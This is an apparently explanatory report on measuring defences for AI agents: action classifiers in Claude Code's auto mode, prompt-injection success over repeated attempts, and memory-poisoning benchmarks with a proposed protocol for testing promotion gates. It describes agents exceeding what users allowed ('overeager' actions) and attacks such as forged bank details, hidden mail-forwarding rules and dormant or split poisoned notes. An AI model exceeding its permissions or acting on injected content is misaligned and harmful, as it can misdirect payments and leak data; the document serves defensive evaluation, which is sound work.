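Anthropic measured wrongly blocked actions on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. It measured misses on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which Claude was trying to help but went beyond what the user had allowed, and on 1,000 artificial attempts to send out confidential data. The fast filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of the tool calls and missed 6.6% of the overeager actions. Adding the second stage reduced wrong blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

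BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a much harsher independent test. The requests were deliberately unclear about which targets the user meant, and authorised and unauthorised targets were placed side by side. Claude Opus, with human verification, judged whether the guard had handled each of 253 actions correctly.

| Test of auto mode | Unauthorised actions missed | Authorised actions wrongly blocked |
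|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real overeager actions and real traffic | 17% | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, artificial data theft and the same traffic | 5.7% | 0.4% |
| Independent test, all 253 actions | 81.0% | 19.8% |
| Independent test, the 160 actions in the classifier's tier | 70.3% | 31.9% |

The independent result doesn't refute Anthropic's, because the two tests used different actions. Anthropic's 17% miss rate is also uncertain, because about nine misses out of 52 is compatible with a true rate between roughly 9% and 30%.

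The independent result depends partly on the choice of denominator. The guard stopped 27 of 142 unauthorised actions, a block rate of 19%. The percentages in the table imply that only 91 of the 142 were in the tier that the classifier checks. The other 51 were in tiers that skip the classifier, so improving it could not have stopped them. The block rate rises to 30% if we exclude those 51 as low-risk, as Anthropic's tiers would, while counting them means treating the definition of low-risk as one of the guard's weaknesses.

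Including low-risk actions lowers the rate of wrong blocks. All 22 wrong blocks were among the 69 authorised actions that the classifier checked, a rate of 31.9%. Adding 42 authorised actions that it never checked lowers the rate to 19.8%. Anthropic's 0.4% may be low partly for the same reason, since it describes the whole system on ordinary tool calls, many of which were probably harmless. For the bookkeeping assistant, the relevant figure is the share of genuine payments blocked.

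Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged the user's consent. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to overwrite the project's history. A version of the classifier that saw only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. Adding the user's messages corrected that, but the classifier could then misread what the user had agreed to.

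The August tests of auto mode were more favourable. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment where human testers refused 13.6% of them. Anthropic also had the safety company Apollo Research attack the guard, then strengthened it and had Apollo test it again, partly with attacks Anthropic had never seen. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Neither result comes with a matching rate of wrong blocks, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from blocking more actions overall, including safe ones.

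### Limiting what untrusted text can cause

Auto mode's classifier does not receive tool outputs, so an injected email may mislead the agent but can't directly influence the classifier. The drawback is that the classifier can't trace where a value came from. If it checked the April payment, its input would include a request to pay an invoice and an account number that the user never mentioned, but nothing to show whether the number came from the company's records or from a stranger.

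CaMeL, a design by researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, divides an agent's work between two language models. One reads only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The other, which has no tools, reads the emails and web pages and extracts values such as an account number. The system that runs the program records where each value came from and checks it against a policy before every tool call. An email can still supply a false account number, but it can't add a payment to a program written to sort email. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues report that CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

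A block rate is a poor measure of such a design, because most unauthorised actions never become attempts. The tester needs to look at the cases the design leaves open. For example, when the user asks the assistant to pay the April invoice, the program contains a payment, and only a policy on account numbers from outsiders would stop the money from going to the wrong account. That policy would also interrupt the payment if the payee had really changed banks. Since the assistant takes the number from its notes, the policy works only if the notes still record that an outsider supplied it.

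### One attempt or many

System cards usually report how often injections succeed, and the answer depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. The formula for false alarms across several outputs applies here too. At 1% per attempt, 100 independent attempts give

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

or 63%, so a defence that sounds nearly perfect would probably fail against a persistent attacker.

Real attempts are not independent. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attacks on that older model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. The formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. The measured rates are probably lower because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, and once the attacker has broken the easy ones, further attempts add little. In the extreme case, where attacks always succeed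 in one scenario in a hundred and never in the rest, the success rate stays at 1% however many attempts the attacker makes. But an attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formula predicts.

The way successes are counted can also hide how much protection remains. In the stronger Shade test, the screen cut the success rate per attempt against Opus 5 by 80%, but the attacker still broke all 40 scenarios when allowed 200 attempts at each. Anthropic calls this test highly permissive, because Shade trained on the same scenarios and real attackers risk detection each time they try. An attacker can also spread attempts over many victims. If an email with a 1% chance of success goes to 1,000 similar companies, it will succeed at about ten on average, whether or not the attempts are independent.

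The most useful figures for comparing developers come from a benchmark that Gray Swan built from public competitions. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes one competition in which 464 participants made over 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and every model failed at least once. The benchmark's version in Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, chosen because they worked on several models. The attacks aim at harm such as data theft, data destruction and unwanted payments.

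| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, failed 9.2% of the time within 15 attempts, and most others failed 24% to 53% of the time. The Claude models ran without safeguards specific to injections, but Gray Swan tested the others through their public services, which may have had some. In a separate browser test, 29 of 1,100 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 without such safeguards, and none succeeded with auto mode on. Because auto mode had only about 29 dangerous cases to stop, its true miss rate could still be nearly 10%.

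Some of the figures for Fable 5.1 describe an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers instead when a classifier suspects that a request involves hacking. In the stronger Shade test, this happened to about 64% of requests. All the successful attacks were among those requests and none were among the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself, so a safeguard against one kind of misuse had made the product easier to hijack.

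Rates from different editions of a benchmark are not comparable. In July, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quoted attack success rates for Opus 5 of 0.2% with one attempt and 2.0% with 15. The later card gives 0.4% and 4.8% for the same model, after Gray Swan's test grew by nine scenarios and 670 attacks. The later test also let classifiers redirect some requests to older models.

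Gray Swan publishes test results for AI models, including Google's Gemini 4 models, in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, but keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* puts attackers' success rate within 15 attacks at 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon, with Anthropic's models close behind. The worst result was 94.3%, for Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fable 5.1's 1.0% comes from a different set of results, so it doesn't show that Fable 5.1 is safer than Gemini 4.

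OpenAI's figures are harder to interpret. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that score from OpenAI's tests of the model, so about 2.9% of the injections worked. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI tested the earlier GPT-5.5 against known attacks on the connectors that link the model to other services, and published a single score with no results for repeated attempts. If the 2.9% is also a rate for single attempts, the formula gives a chance of about 35% that at least one of 15 independent attempts works. But if a few scenarios account for most of the failures, the true figure could be close to 2.9%.

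## How is it measured whether poisoned content is kept out of trusted memory?

An action guard can stop the April payment to the merchant's impostor. A promotion gate acts earlier, when the system decides how far to trust the note about the new account. Measuring the gate requires more record-keeping than measuring a screen or a guard, because a poisoned item can end up in several places, only one of which is trusted memory.

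### Where a poisoned item can end up

The system may never store a poisoned item, either because a filter dropped it or because the agent saw nothing worth saving. It may also quarantine the item, keep it as a low-trust reference, or promote it to trusted memory. A tester who searches the memory files for the attacker's account number and counts every match as a failure will mark down a system that quarantined the item or kept it at low trust, even though both responses kept it out of trusted memory.

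Suppose a tester sends 100 poisoned emails and gets these (invented) results:

| Outcome | Poisoned items |
|---|---|
| Never stored | 28 |
| Quarantined on arrival | 12 |
| Entered the low-trust store, not promoted | 54 |
| Entered the low-trust store, then promoted | 6 |

Sixty items entered the low-trust store and came up for promotion. The gate refused 54 of them, so the promotion-prevention rate is 54 / 60, or 90%. The other six were promoted, so 94 of the 100 poisoned emails stayed out of trusted memory for any reason, an overall rate of 94%. If only ten items had come up for promotion and the gate had let six through, the overall rate would still be 94%, but the gate's own rate would be 40%.

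The gate's rate depends on which component quarantined the items. If the gate itself had quarantined the 12 items, they would count as candidates it refused, and its rate would be 66 / 72, or 92%. The tester therefore has to record which component stopped each item as well as where the item ended up.

### A gate that refused everything

Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, report a result that depends heavily on the denominator. Their agent answers questions about hospital records and uses one memory shared by all staff. They sent it 101 poisoned queries, each meant to plant a false redirection in its memory, such as a note to use patient B's records whenever someone asks about patient A. A guard model gave each candidate memory a trust score between 0 and 1, based on checks such as whether the agent's code was safe and its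 answer correct. A gate then stored only the candidates with high scores.

In the first run, with GPT-4o-mini as both agent and guard, the gate rejected all 23 candidates that reached it, only two of which came from poisoned queries. Sunil and colleagues report a blocking rate of 1.98% (2 of 101 poisoned queries) and a leakage rate of 0%. The promotion-prevention rate is 100% (2 of 2 poisoned candidates). The other 99 poisoned queries never became candidates, many of them probably because an earlier check had stopped them. All three rates are correct, but none measures the main problem, which is that the gate also rejected the 21 legitimate candidates, so the agent finished the run with an empty memory.

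The second run used Gemini 2.0 Flash and had the opposite problem. The gate stored 82 of 151 candidates, all with a perfect trust score of 1.0, and 54 of the 82 were poisoned. Sunil and colleagues don't say how many of the 69 rejected candidates were poisoned. If all 101 poisoned queries became candidates, the gate stored 53% of the poisoned entries and 56% of the legitimate ones (28 of 50), so it hardly distinguished between them. A stricter threshold would not have helped, because the stored entries all had the same score, whether poisoned or legitimate.

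The guard also had an advantage it could not have in a hospital, because part of the trust score came from comparing the agent's answers with the correct answers in the dataset.

### Storing a claim without trusting it

Besides the three memory zones described earlier, ZoneClaw divides the agent into four processes. An Observer reads emails and web pages and writes claims, with their sources, into the untrusted zone, but it can't send messages or take any other outward action. A Gatekeeper, which serves as the promotion gate, is the only process that can move claims into the trusted zone. A Planner and an Executor carry out the user's tasks using the policy and the trusted zone, without reading the untrusted zone. No process both reads the attacker's text and acts on the outside world. The Observer can't read the policy either, so it can't reword a claim to fit the conditions for promotion.

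Ma and colleagues tested this design with four attacks. Two add a hidden side effect, either a secret copy of each email or an extra copy of each chat post. The other two replace a trusted source with a false documentation site or a false shop. In each trial, the agent first encountered the attacker's text during a legitimate task. A fresh session then started from the saved memory files and received an ordinary request. Each attack was tested with four language models and two ways of starting the first task, with 15 trials of each combination, for a total of 480 trials.

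Without a defence, the attacker reached the goal in 372 of the 480 trials (78%). With ZoneClaw, the attacker succeeded in 6 (1.3%), and the agent completed the user's task in 458 (95%). All six successes were on the model Qwen3.7-Plus and used the false documentation site. That attack resembles the merchant's email more than the two hidden side effects do, because it also replaces a trusted detail with a false one.

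Ma and colleagues measured where the attacks stopped using the crossing success rate, the share of trials in which the attacker's claim moved from the untrusted zone to the trusted one. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, ZoneClaw retained the claim in 119 of 120 trials and promoted it in none. The crossing success rate divides by all trials, so 100% minus that rate equals the promotion-prevention rate only if the system retains every claim, as it nearly did here. An Observer that saved only half the claims would lower the crossing success rate without improving the gate.

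The insertion success rate is a weighted score. A claim in a file that the agent loads at every start counts as 1, a claim in a dated note as 0.5, and a claim in most other text files as 0.25. A score of 0.5 could therefore mean that the agent stored the claim in a file loaded at every start in half the trials, or in a dated note in every trial.

### Testing both halves of the decision

Ma and colleagues tested the Gatekeeper's choices with two otherwise identical versions of the email task. In 30 trials, the unread mail contained only three harmless facts: a travel code, a project codename and a provisional engineering label. In another 30, it contained only the attacker's email, which said that outgoing mail must be secretly copied to a "compliance" address.

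The Gatekeeper promoted all three harmless facts to trusted memory in 30 of 30 trials and the attacker's rule in 0 of 30. Both measurements are needed because a gate that promoted everything or nothing would still get a perfect score on one of them.

However, the harmless items were plain facts without instructions, while the attacker's item was a standing rule. A gate that promoted every plain fact and rejected every new rule would get the same perfect result. To rule that out, a tester would need to add a legitimate new rule and a false plain fact. The harmless facts also seem to have been new to the agent, in which case trusted memory held nothing to confirm them. The Gatekeeper may therefore promote an ordinary-looking claim as long as it doesn't conflict with anything, so a false project codename might get through.

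The gate blocked the tested attacks designed with knowledge of how it worked. One strategy put fake evidence of approval in the same email as the malicious rule, and another split the rule across two emails so that each looked harmless. Neither got a claim promoted in 15 trials, because the planted evidence was in the untrusted zone and could not confirm anything. Repeating the rule in ten consecutive sessions also failed, though Ma and colleagues ran that test only three times.

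Ma and colleagues also tried keeping the zones but copying every claim into trusted memory without a check. With the hidden side effects, the agent completed 20 of 30 user tasks, compared with 30 of 30 when it had no defence. They attribute this to the Executor treating the copied claims as already vetted, which suggests that calling a store "trusted" can do harm if nothing checks what enters it.

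### Gates at four points

MAPLE-Guard, which protects agents that share a memory, has four gates. The write gate rejects an item, quarantines it, rewrites it with a warning that it is unverified, or allows it. The retrieval gate filters what enters an agent's context. The promotion gate controls whether a private note enters the shared memory, and the reuse gate checks whether another agent may read it. The first three gates use a risk score built from eight signals, including the item's source, its history and phrases such as "validated" or "correct answer". The promotion gate has the lowest cut-off of the three, so it blocks items at risk scores the other two would accept.

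Xiong and colleagues compared the full system of four gates with a version that filtered only at retrieval, using the same risk score. They measured defence success as the share of tasks on which enough of the agents gave a correct answer. On a test in which agents choose actions in simulated apps, defence success was 65.0% with the retrieval filter alone and 88.4% with the full system. The full system also reduced the share of agents' outputs that failed after retrieving poison from 21.6% to 0.1%. In a separate test on long chat histories, removing the promotion gate lowered defence success from 73.6% to 60.0%, a larger drop than removing any other gate caused.

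Much of the benefit depends on feedback that a working system may not have. After each task, MAPLE-Guard used the benchmark evaluator's verdict on whether the answer was right to adjust its trust in the memories involved. When Xiong and colleagues withheld that feedback, defence success with all four gates fell from 88.4% to 67.7%, only slightly above the 65.0% that the retrieval filter achieved with the feedback. The bookkeeping assistant would get no such feedback about a payment to the wrong account until the merchant complained.

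These scores count correct answers rather than promoted items, so they are not promotion-prevention rates. Xiong and colleagues also don't report how many useful notes the gate promoted. Under their rules, a note still labelled "external" can't enter the shared memory, so a genuine email from the merchant would be refused along with the forged one. Without attacks, MAPLE-Guard changed the task success rate by −1.5 to +7.0 percentage points, so the refusals did little harm on those benchmarks. They might do more harm in an office that gets most of its facts by email.

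The gate in *Forget to Improve* (2026) is more permissive towards outside content. It scores each entry on where it came from and how much it reads like an instruction, admitting genuine insights from other agents and demoting poisoned entries that contain instructions. Injections succeeded about 80% of the time when the score left out origin, and none succeeded when it was included. But the gate may be weak against false facts that aren't phrased as instructions, because they would resemble genuine insights on both counts.

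A system can also restrict what a promoted item can contain. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) proposes that trusted memory accept only structured entries with little authority, and acknowledges that this makes memory less expressive. Such a format would accommodate an account number, but might not accommodate a note that the merchant prefers a phone call before large payments. If the system refuses the note, a tester should count it as a useful fact refused.

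### Polluted content and routine saving

How much poisoned content reaches the check before trusted memory depends partly on how the user asks the agent to save things. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied a version of OpenClaw from January 2026. OpenClaw's heartbeat feature wakes the agent at intervals to check email, news or social feeds. These checks run in the same session as the user's conversation, so what the agent reads in the background stays in its context even if the user never sees it.

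In the experiment, the agent read a misleading post on a copy of a social network for AI agents during a heartbeat. The post might recommend a software version with a known security hole or cite a research paper that doesn't exist, but it gave the agent no instructions. The agent then did some unrelated tasks, and the user asked it to save its memory in one of several ways, none of which mentioned the post.

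| What the user asked | Saved, agent sent to the post | Saved, post among 19 harmless ones |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% |
| A casual hint to jot down anything interesting | 26.7% | 8.9% |
| A polite request to save what it had learned | 40.0% | 17.8% |
| An instruction to save everything important | 64.4% | 13.3% |
| An instruction to review the session and save useful findings to the memory file | 91.1% | 28.9% |

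With nine scenarios and five agent personalities, each figure seems to cover 45 runs. The dip from 17.8% to 13.3% would then be a difference of two runs, which could easily be chance. The overall rise with stronger requests is much too large to be chance. All the agents used one small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Zhang and colleagues note that OpenClaw's developers have since proposed changing how the session record keeps heartbeat turns.

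Even without a promotion gate, this agent kept 100% of the misleading posts out of memory when nobody asked it to save anything. A tester who added a gate but never asked the agent to save would get the same perfect score and might credit the gate. Every test of a gate therefore needs one run with the gate on and one with it off, with the same save request in both. In the first session of ZoneClaw's email task, the agent was asked to update its memory, which helps explain why so many of the attacker's claims reached the Gatekeeper.

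### How a summary turns hearsay into fact

Many memory products have a language model extract "facts" from a conversation and store those instead of the original messages. *Manufactured Confidence* tested what this does to uncertain remarks. In one case, the remark that a user had mentioned Alice's promotion became the stored fact that Alice's clearance is "admin". Two products, mem0 and LangMem, turned the hearsay into a confident statement for all five phrasings tested, while a store that kept each message word for word never did. Changing the model behind mem0 made little difference, as each of four models turned the hearsay into a confident statement for at least four of the five phrasings.

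A third product, Zep, did better with one kind of doubt. When told that someone was "probably" an administrator, it did not store this as established fact for any of 12 people, but it did for 11 of the 12 when the claim was presented as a rumour.

A promotion gate that runs after this step receives the rewritten sentence without the doubt that might have led the gate to reject it. The same thing happens without an attacker. If Alice really was an administrator but lost the role in a conversation the agent never saw, the store still holds a confident statement that she has it.

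Instructing the extracting model to preserve doubt reduced the share of requests that the agent wrongly granted on hearsay from 45% to 10%, and the agent still acted on statements people had made confidently. This protects against honest rumours more than against attackers, who can write confidently, as the merchant's impostor did.

### Fixing the origin when the note is written

Louck argues that a memory's origin must be permanently recorded when the memory is written, because later steps can erase the evidence in three ways. The agent can summarise an attacker's web page, so that the note looks like the agent's own. A trusted tool can repeat text that the attacker supplied. Or the attacker can plant several items that seem to confirm each other.

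Louck tested the argument with a model checker, a program that works through every state a small formal system can reach, on a system with three memory slots and up to two sessions. When the system did not record each item's origin at writing time, the checker found a route from outside text to a harmful action. When the system recorded origins and applied a strict rule for raising an item's trust, the checker found no such route in 3,270 states. Louck extends the result to larger memories with an argument partly checked by computer and partly worked out by hand.

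Experiments with eight language models had similar results. Attacks disguised in these three ways succeeded 68% of the time with no defence, and just as often with a defence that scored the content. A defence that tracked which memory each note derived from cut the success rate to 47%, and Louck's design cut it to 0%. The design also worked on top of mem0, whose rewriting could not remove the record of a note's origin because it was stored separately from the text. Ordinary code enforces the rule, so the design doesn't depend on the agent heeding a label.

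An agent can't learn from its email unless outside claims have some way to gain authority. Louck's design allows an action based on such a claim if two independent trusted sources support it, or if the user approves that specific action. Removing this route left attack success at 0% but cut the share of legitimate tasks completed from 96% to 77%. The design's 100% score on legitimate actions covers only those supported by trusted sources. It never carried out a legitimate action automatically without that support, so the assistant would ask the user before paying the real merchant's new account.

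All of this assumes the origin labels are correct. If an attacker took over a supplier portal that the system treats as a trusted tool, false account details would arrive with a trusted label. Requiring two sources limits the damage. However, if the tester assigns the labels, the test doesn't measure how often a real system gets them wrong.

### A protocol for testing a promotion gate

The following procedure avoids most of the problems above.

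1. Write the candidates in pairs. For each false claim, write a true one of the same kind, in similar words and from the same type of sender, such as a forged change of bank details and a real one. Include plain facts as well as standing rules. For some of the true claims, put confirmation somewhere the attacker can't write. Report the true claims without confirmation separately, since a careful gate should hold them back.
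2. Use every route by which the agent writes to memory, including summaries, saved procedures and background reading. Keep the save request the same throughout, and repeat the test with the gate switched off.
3. Hide the answers from the gate. It should not learn which items are poisoned, or whether the agent's later answers were right, unless it would have that information in real use.
4. Inspect the whole store before any later task begins, and judge entries by meaning. A search for the original wording would miss the note about Alice's clearance. In one ZoneClaw trial the agent stored the attacker's rule without the address, which a search for the address would also miss. An LLM judge can do most of the reading if a person checks a sample. Note whether each entry still shows its source and any doubt in the original.
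5. Count every item under one outcome, and record which component stopped it. If the gate scores several properties, log the scores too. In one of the gates that Torres and colleagues built, a model fills in four scores and ordinary code makes the decision, so a tester can see why the gate refused a useful fact.
6. Inspect the store again after several more sessions, because a later summary can promote what the gate refused.

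Suppose the tester in the first example also sent 100 matching true claims, all with confirmation available (again, the numbers are invented):

| Outcome | Poisoned | Useful |
|---|---|---|
| Never stored | 28 | 22 |
| Quarantined on arrival | 12 | 8 |
| Entered the low-trust store, not promoted | 54 | 21 |
| Entered the low-trust store, then promoted | 6 | 49 |

The gate blocked 54 of the 60 poisoned claims that reached it, a promotion-prevention rate of 90%, and promoted 49 of the 70 useful facts, or 70%. Of all the items sent, 6% of the poisoned claims and 49% of the useful facts entered trusted memory. A more lenient gate could recover at most 21 of the 51 useful facts that were lost. The other 30 never reached the gate, so the tester would have to look for the cause in the screen, the quarantine rules or the agent's own choice of what to save.

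## What does a stored poisoned memory do in later sessions?

In the last example, 6 of 100 poisoned claims entered trusted memory. That doesn't tell the company how many wrong payments to expect. For MPBench, we multiplied the storage rate by the rate of later influence. Splitting later influence into retrieval and action gives, for one later task,

chance of harm = chance the agent stores the poison × chance it then retrieves the poison × chance it then acts on it

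The agent can also act on the same poisoned note many times or copy it into new notes, so the harm can differ greatly between two agents that store poisoned notes at the same rate.

### Following the poison through later tasks

Yang and colleagues built their benchmark to measure each of these steps. They combined AgentDojo's tasks into 155 sequences, called trajectories, of 3 to 60 tasks. Each task is a separate session. The agent starts with an empty context, receives whatever its memory system retrieves, does the task, and then writes a record of the session to memory. The attacker's text appears once, in a tool output, usually in the first session. The attacker's goals, such as sending a particular email or transferring $10 to a particular account, are easy to check.

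The table gives results for five memory systems on the 93 trajectories that involve only one kind of work, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent.

| Memory system | Poison stored | Poison retrieved, share of later tasks | Acted on, share of those tasks | Acted on, share of all later tasks | Trajectories with at least one such task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 23.4% | 21.0% | 45.7% |
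| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 23.7% | 20.4% | 38.7% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 23.6% | 15.3% | 16.7% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 13.9% | 7.9% | 14.5% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 23.2% | 7.8% | 24.7% |

A-MEM keeps each session as a note and links related notes. It retrieved the poison in 89.84% of later tasks, and the agent acted on it in 23.39% of those. The attacker therefore succeeded in 21.02% of all later tasks, the product of the two rates. The storage rate should not be multiplied in as well, because the retrieval rate already covers all later tasks, including those in runs where the poison was never stored.

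Four of the five systems stored the poison at least 97% of the time, yet the share of later tasks harmed ranged from 7.8% to 21.0%. Most of that difference arose at retrieval. Graphiti turns text into a graph of facts and returns only the facts. In one banking run, it had stored the poison word for word, but the facts it returned did not include the poison.

An attack can be stored less often and still do more harm. Yang and colleagues had a language model refine the attack text for each memory system. With the refined text, Letta stored the poison slightly less often (95.7%), but the harm tripled, from 15.3% to 46.3% of later tasks, because the agent acted on 64.1% of the retrievals instead of 23.6%. Testing only the session in which the poison arrives can also understate the harm. With Graphiti, the agent followed the refined attack in 4.3% of those sessions, but it did so in at least one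 later session in 30.1% of trajectories.

A memory that already holds many harmless conversations gives some protection. In another test, the agent's memory began with about 48 sessions of ordinary conversation. Letta still stored the poison in 96.0% of runs, but the agent never acted on it. Without the earlier conversations, it had acted on the poison in 37.9% of the same runs. The other four systems also did less harm when they started with these conversations, so tests that start with an empty memory probably overstate the danger to a long-standing user.

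### Counting tasks or counting trajectories

Memora links the facts it extracts to the original sessions. With the long conversation history, its agent acted on the poison in 5.32% of later tasks but in 45.16% of trajectories. The second figure is higher because a trajectory has about 21 later tasks on average and counts as harmful if any one of them is. Yang and colleagues ran each of the 31 trajectories with four attacker goals, so 45.16% is 56 of 124 runs, and 5.32% is about 138 harmful tasks, or two to three in each affected run. If those tasks had been spread randomly across the 124 runs, about 59% of the runs would have contained at least one, so the harm was somewhat concentrated in particular runs.

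Systems can rank differently on the two rates. In the table, the agent with Letta acted on the poison in twice as many tasks as the agent with Graphiti, but in fewer trajectories. Once an agent with Letta acted on the poison, it usually kept doing so, probably because Letta includes a block of core memory in the agent's context in every session.

Which rate matters more depends on the harm. An attacker who wants a password needs to succeed only once, so the share of trajectories is the more useful measure. If an attacker has replaced a supplier's account number, the loss grows with every invoice paid to the false account, and the share of tasks reflects it better. The share of trajectories also rises with the number of tasks in each trajectory, so it means little unless the tester reports that number.

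### When the poison spreads

Yang and colleagues call it persistence when an agent retrieves entries it wrote in the session where the poison arrived, and propagation when it retrieves poisoned entries written later. Of the sessions in which A-MEM retrieved poison, 60.3% involved only the original entries, 8.0% only later ones and 31.7% both. With the refined attacks, 62.8% of such sessions involved later entries.

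The later entries can appear when the agent acts on the poison and then records what it did. They are not just copies of old memories, because the benchmark keeps retrieved text out of each new record. After the April payment, for instance, the bookkeeping assistant's memory might hold a record of an invoice successfully paid to 4471 2093. In May that record would look like evidence that the account is genuine, so deleting the March note would no longer be enough to remove the poison.

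Poisoned text can also enter memory by a route that storage tests don't cover. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studied the instruction files that the coding agents Claude Code and Codex read as they work. Outside content rarely got an agent to overwrite these files, so a test of that route would give a storage rate near zero. But attack text already in the files could influence the agent in that session and later ones, and users can put it there by copying a stranger's published configuration. Alongside attack success, *Bad Memory* reports a persistence rate, which it defines as the share of trials in which the text is still in the files after the last session, whether or not the agent obeyed it.

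### Waiting for a related request

A false memory can sit unused until the user raises a related subject. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, call this sleeper memory poisoning. In their experiments, a document led an assistant to save something false about its user, such as that the user likes a certain brand or wants exported files uploaded to a certain address. The researchers then started new conversations without the document, and half of the new requests were related to the false memory. The table gives the lowest and highest results among six models.

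| Later request | Retrieved, if stored | Used, if retrieved | Whole attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation, related | 90–95% | 42–85% | 41.0–73.9% |
| Conversation, unrelated | 3–8% | 0–6% | 0–1.0% |
| Agent task, related | 94–98% | 60–89% | 3.0–66.0% |
| Agent task, unrelated | 13–18% | 6–17% | 0–5.0% |

A tester who tried only unrelated requests would conclude that the poison was almost harmless. The figures for unrelated requests also depend on how the system retrieves memories. Here, a language model picked out the relevant memories. A common alternative retrieves a fixed number of the memories closest in meaning to the request, even if none are close. That method retrieved the poison for 98% to 99% of the unrelated agent tasks.

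The introduction to *Hidden in Memory* gives 60–89% as the rate at which assistants retrieve poisoned memories in agent tasks, but the results show that it is the rate at which they use memories already retrieved. Claude Sonnet 4.6 helps explain the wide range for related agent tasks. It stored only 6.5% of the false memories meant to cause an action, but when such a memory was in its context, it acted on it 60% of the time. Almost all of its protection came from not storing the memory, so it would be exposed if the memory arrived some other way.

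Pulipaka and colleagues measured use separately by putting the false memories directly into the agent's memory, including some that the model had refused to save. This gives every model the same number of trials, but rates from different sets of memories can't safely be multiplied. Suppose half of the attacks are crude and half subtle, and the agent retrieves everything it stores. It stores 10% of the crude ones and would act on 90% of them, while it stores 90% of the subtle ones and would act on 10%. Storage and use both average 50%, and multiplying these averages gives a success rate of 25%, but only 9% of each kind of attack actually succeeds. The tester should therefore follow the same attacks from beginning to end and keep the failures in the denominator, as Pulipaka and colleagues do in a separate end-to-end analysis.

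An agent that ignores a poisoned memory rarely tells the user about it. Gemini 3.1 Pro left the false memory unused in 94 of 200 agent tasks, but openly refused to follow it in only one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 openly refused in 49 of 134. A user who isn't told about the memory has no reason to delete it, so it stays in place for the next related request.

### From a supplier's PDF to a payment

*MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) follows the same poisoned content through storage, action and repair. In one example, similar to the merchant's email, a supplier's PDF contains a payment instruction valid only until 30 June. The agent saves the payment details but not the expiry date, and in July it sends a payment to an obsolete account.

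The benchmark has 310 cases, each with three stages. In the Write stage, the agent encounters the attacker's content during an ordinary task and may store it. In the Execute stage, a user unaware of the attack gives the agent a related task. The Forget stage starts from a separate copy of the poisoned memory, and the agent has to repair the damage. Chen and colleagues ran every case once in each of 24 configurations, which combine two agent programs (OpenClaw and Hermes), four memory systems and three language models. An LLM judge decided most of the outcomes, and it agreed with two human annotators on about 91% of a sample.

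Averaged over the 24 configurations, the attacks got this far:

| Step | Share of all cases | Share of cases that passed the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Agent wrote something to memory | 91.1% | |
| The poison was in memory afterwards | 84.2% | 92% |
| Agent recalled it in the later task | 76.1% | 90% |
| Agent let it guide its decisions | 53.7% | 71% |
| The intended harm followed | 50.3% | 94% |

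The poison was most likely to fail when the agent decided whether to follow it, so setups with very different storage rates could have similar attack success rates. Hermes with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and one version of Mem0 stored 98.1% of the poison, and 59.7% of attacks succeeded. OpenClaw with GPT-5.5 and its own memory files stored 77.4%, and 57.1% of attacks succeeded.

The 50.3% is much higher than the 21.0% of later tasks that A-MEM lost in the earlier table, mainly because the two benchmarks choose later tasks differently. Chen and colleagues wrote each later task to touch on the poisoned subject, while Yang and colleagues used whatever task came next. MemSecBench also lets the attacker speak to the agent directly in some cases. Its 50.3% is best read as the risk once a relevant task comes up.

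### Notes that are harmless one at a time

Attackers can also spread a false claim over several notes. An example in Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), *MemPoison*, uses three remarks: a company has two systems for releasing software, the new one is faster, and the new one is at a certain address. The address belongs to the attacker, but no single remark gives an order or looks alarming. When the agent retrieves all three, it concludes that it should send the next release to the attacker's address.

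Gao and colleagues compared such attacks with single poisoned records and with dormant ones, which take effect only in a particular situation, such as when the agent prepares an end-of-month report. They tested 1,227 cases on ten models. The table shows how often the agent gave the attacker's answer.

| Defence | Single record | Several records together | Dormant record |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
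| Consistency check before storing | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Favouring reliable sources at retrieval | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% |
| Several defences combined | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% |

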